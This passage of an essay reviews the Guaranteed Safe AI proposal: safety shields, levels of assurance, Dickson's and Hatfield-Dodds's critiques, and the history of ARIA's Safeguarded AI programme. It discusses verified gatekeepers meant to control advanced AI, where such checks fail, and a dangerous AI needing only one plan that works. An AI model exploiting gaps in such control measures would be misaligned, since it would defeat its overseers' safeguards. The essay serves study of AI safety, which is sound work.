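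The theorem allows this, because it rules out violations only while the environment does nothing the model excludes. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear, much as in the Simplex architecture. This works if the first sign is harmless. An unexpected slip in A1 would leave time to stop the robot, but in C2 the first sign is the fall itself.

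Engineers could also use a more cautious model, in which every cell might be slippery. The shield would then handle C2 correctly, but it would forbid every move in the second column, so a robot that entered the column could never move again.

In the experiments, shielded agents broke no safety rules while they learned to cross grids, drive a simulated car and play the video game *Seaquest*. In most cases they also learned faster than unshielded agents. Computing a shield for the grids, the car or the tank took at most about two seconds. But the models of the grids were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine relies on gauges that can be wrong.

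### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
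| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where the software can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked. On these scales, the verifier tax experiment had a level 2 specification, and hand-written Cedar rules are level 3. Soteria's full proofs reach level 9, but they hold only relative to its tool contracts, which amount to a very small world model.

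Level 5 for world models has no world model, so the specification has to hold in every possible world. A rule that covers only the AI's own output can meet that standard, but only because it makes no claim about that output's effects.

### Guarantees without certainty

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered two critiques the most substantive. One is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and the other is an essay by Dickson (2024), *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

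Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. Dickson also points out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

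Dickson takes the proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied in a comment that a specification can itself allow some probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also explain how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system should satisfy the specification with probability at least

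(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in 10,000, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports about 90% confidence. For 10,000 steps, the figure falls to 37%.

This reply answers the charge of promising certainty, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε. Engineers can estimate it for a pump from years of records. No such records exist for unprecedented situations, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create many of them.

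### Viruses and people

Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats involve bodies and minds, which nobody can model well enough. Dickson argues that software would have to simulate a new virus and the human body together over years to predict what the virus does to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds also considers modeling the biology far beyond current science.

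A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that the proposal involves narrower questions than Dickson describes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a fixed list, which requires no model of the body, but it would still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. The same paper also describes an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The reader defends the first design, but Dickson's objection still applies to the second.

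Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people as a set of possible actions, without predicting exactly what anyone will do. The verifier has to show that the system is safe for every action in the set. This could work for a robot that must not hit anyone, because the set can include every direction in which a person might step. It is much less promising for a chatbot, whose effects depend on how people react to what it writes. If the set includes every possible reaction, hardly any useful advice will pass verification, and the chatbot ends up like the robot in the second column. Using a smaller set means showing that it leaves out nothing important. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would do this for human psychology, and the proposal has no worked method for it.

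Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That inference is weak, because a dangerous AI needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to account for everything that could go wrong. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model of the world.

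Some theoretical work also favours narrow systems. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as trusted if people assume it is safe. They prove that a system that is both safe and trusted cannot always match or exceed human ability. These definitions are very strict, and the result does not rule out a safe system with a limited job.

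### Measurements and machines

A model of the world also needs accurate data about its starting state. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even with perfect physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow generously for uncertainty. This plan is reasonable for a power grid full of sensors, but it helps little with modeling a brain, which nobody can measure in enough detail.

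Even a correct proof about a machine may not apply to the machine someone is using. A buyer would have to check that the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof and that nobody has added a back door. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build systems from simple verified parts, including hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. They also acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Dickson's objection therefore stands until someone builds such parts and they survive attacks.

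### Putting harm into a formula

Some harms are hard to specify. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and suggest a definition based on cause and effect, in which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

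Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug that damages a patient's hearing, when another drug would have worked without the damage. If the default is good hearing, the recommendation caused harm. But if the patient would have died without treatment, the default might be death, and then the recommendation caused no harm. Somebody has to choose the default and decide how good or bad each outcome is. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm only a starting point, and warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it.

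They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of good behaviour. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers those approaches, but it doesn't supply the missing specification. Their better answer is to start with properties that people can already define, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password, or that a chip works only in a permitted location.

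### Whether AI can write the models

Proponents expect AI to do much of the work. Language models could write world models as readable programs, propose specifications, and find cases where two specifications give different results. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but doubts that it will greatly improve the models and specifications before superintelligence arrives, by which time the help would come too late.

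Since 2024, AI has improved quickly at proofs and programming, as OpenAI's Lean-checked results show. This progress makes the verifier much more plausible, and drafting a model of a machine or a program is now a realistic task for AI. The progress does not yet answer Dickson's doubts about biology, where the missing knowledge has to come from experiments and measurements.

Another reply is to design new systems so that people can verify them. In a comment on Dickson's essay, one of the proponents calls this a central part of the approach he developed with Max Tegmark. Designing for verification suits software and hardware, but not the human body, which nobody can redesign to make it easier to model.

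### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to implement the proposal with Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a budget of £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications.

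In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for £18 million to fund a single team on the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. He thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

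The £18 million went to the tools instead. Ammann, who took over as programme director, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration.

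The new direction avoids the strongest objections because engineers verifying a program mostly need a model of the programming language and the processor, which people designed and can describe exactly. A commenter on Ammann's reply doubts most of the original agenda but considers software security the part worth saving. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified firewall could stop an AI from breaking into a power station, but it would not make a general-purpose AI safe to consult.

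Ammann's plan reports no verified system from the programme itself. Its evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Verified components from HACMS, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real equipment, including a helicopter with people on board. The plan also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question, which was Dickson's objection about the machine in the room.

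ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
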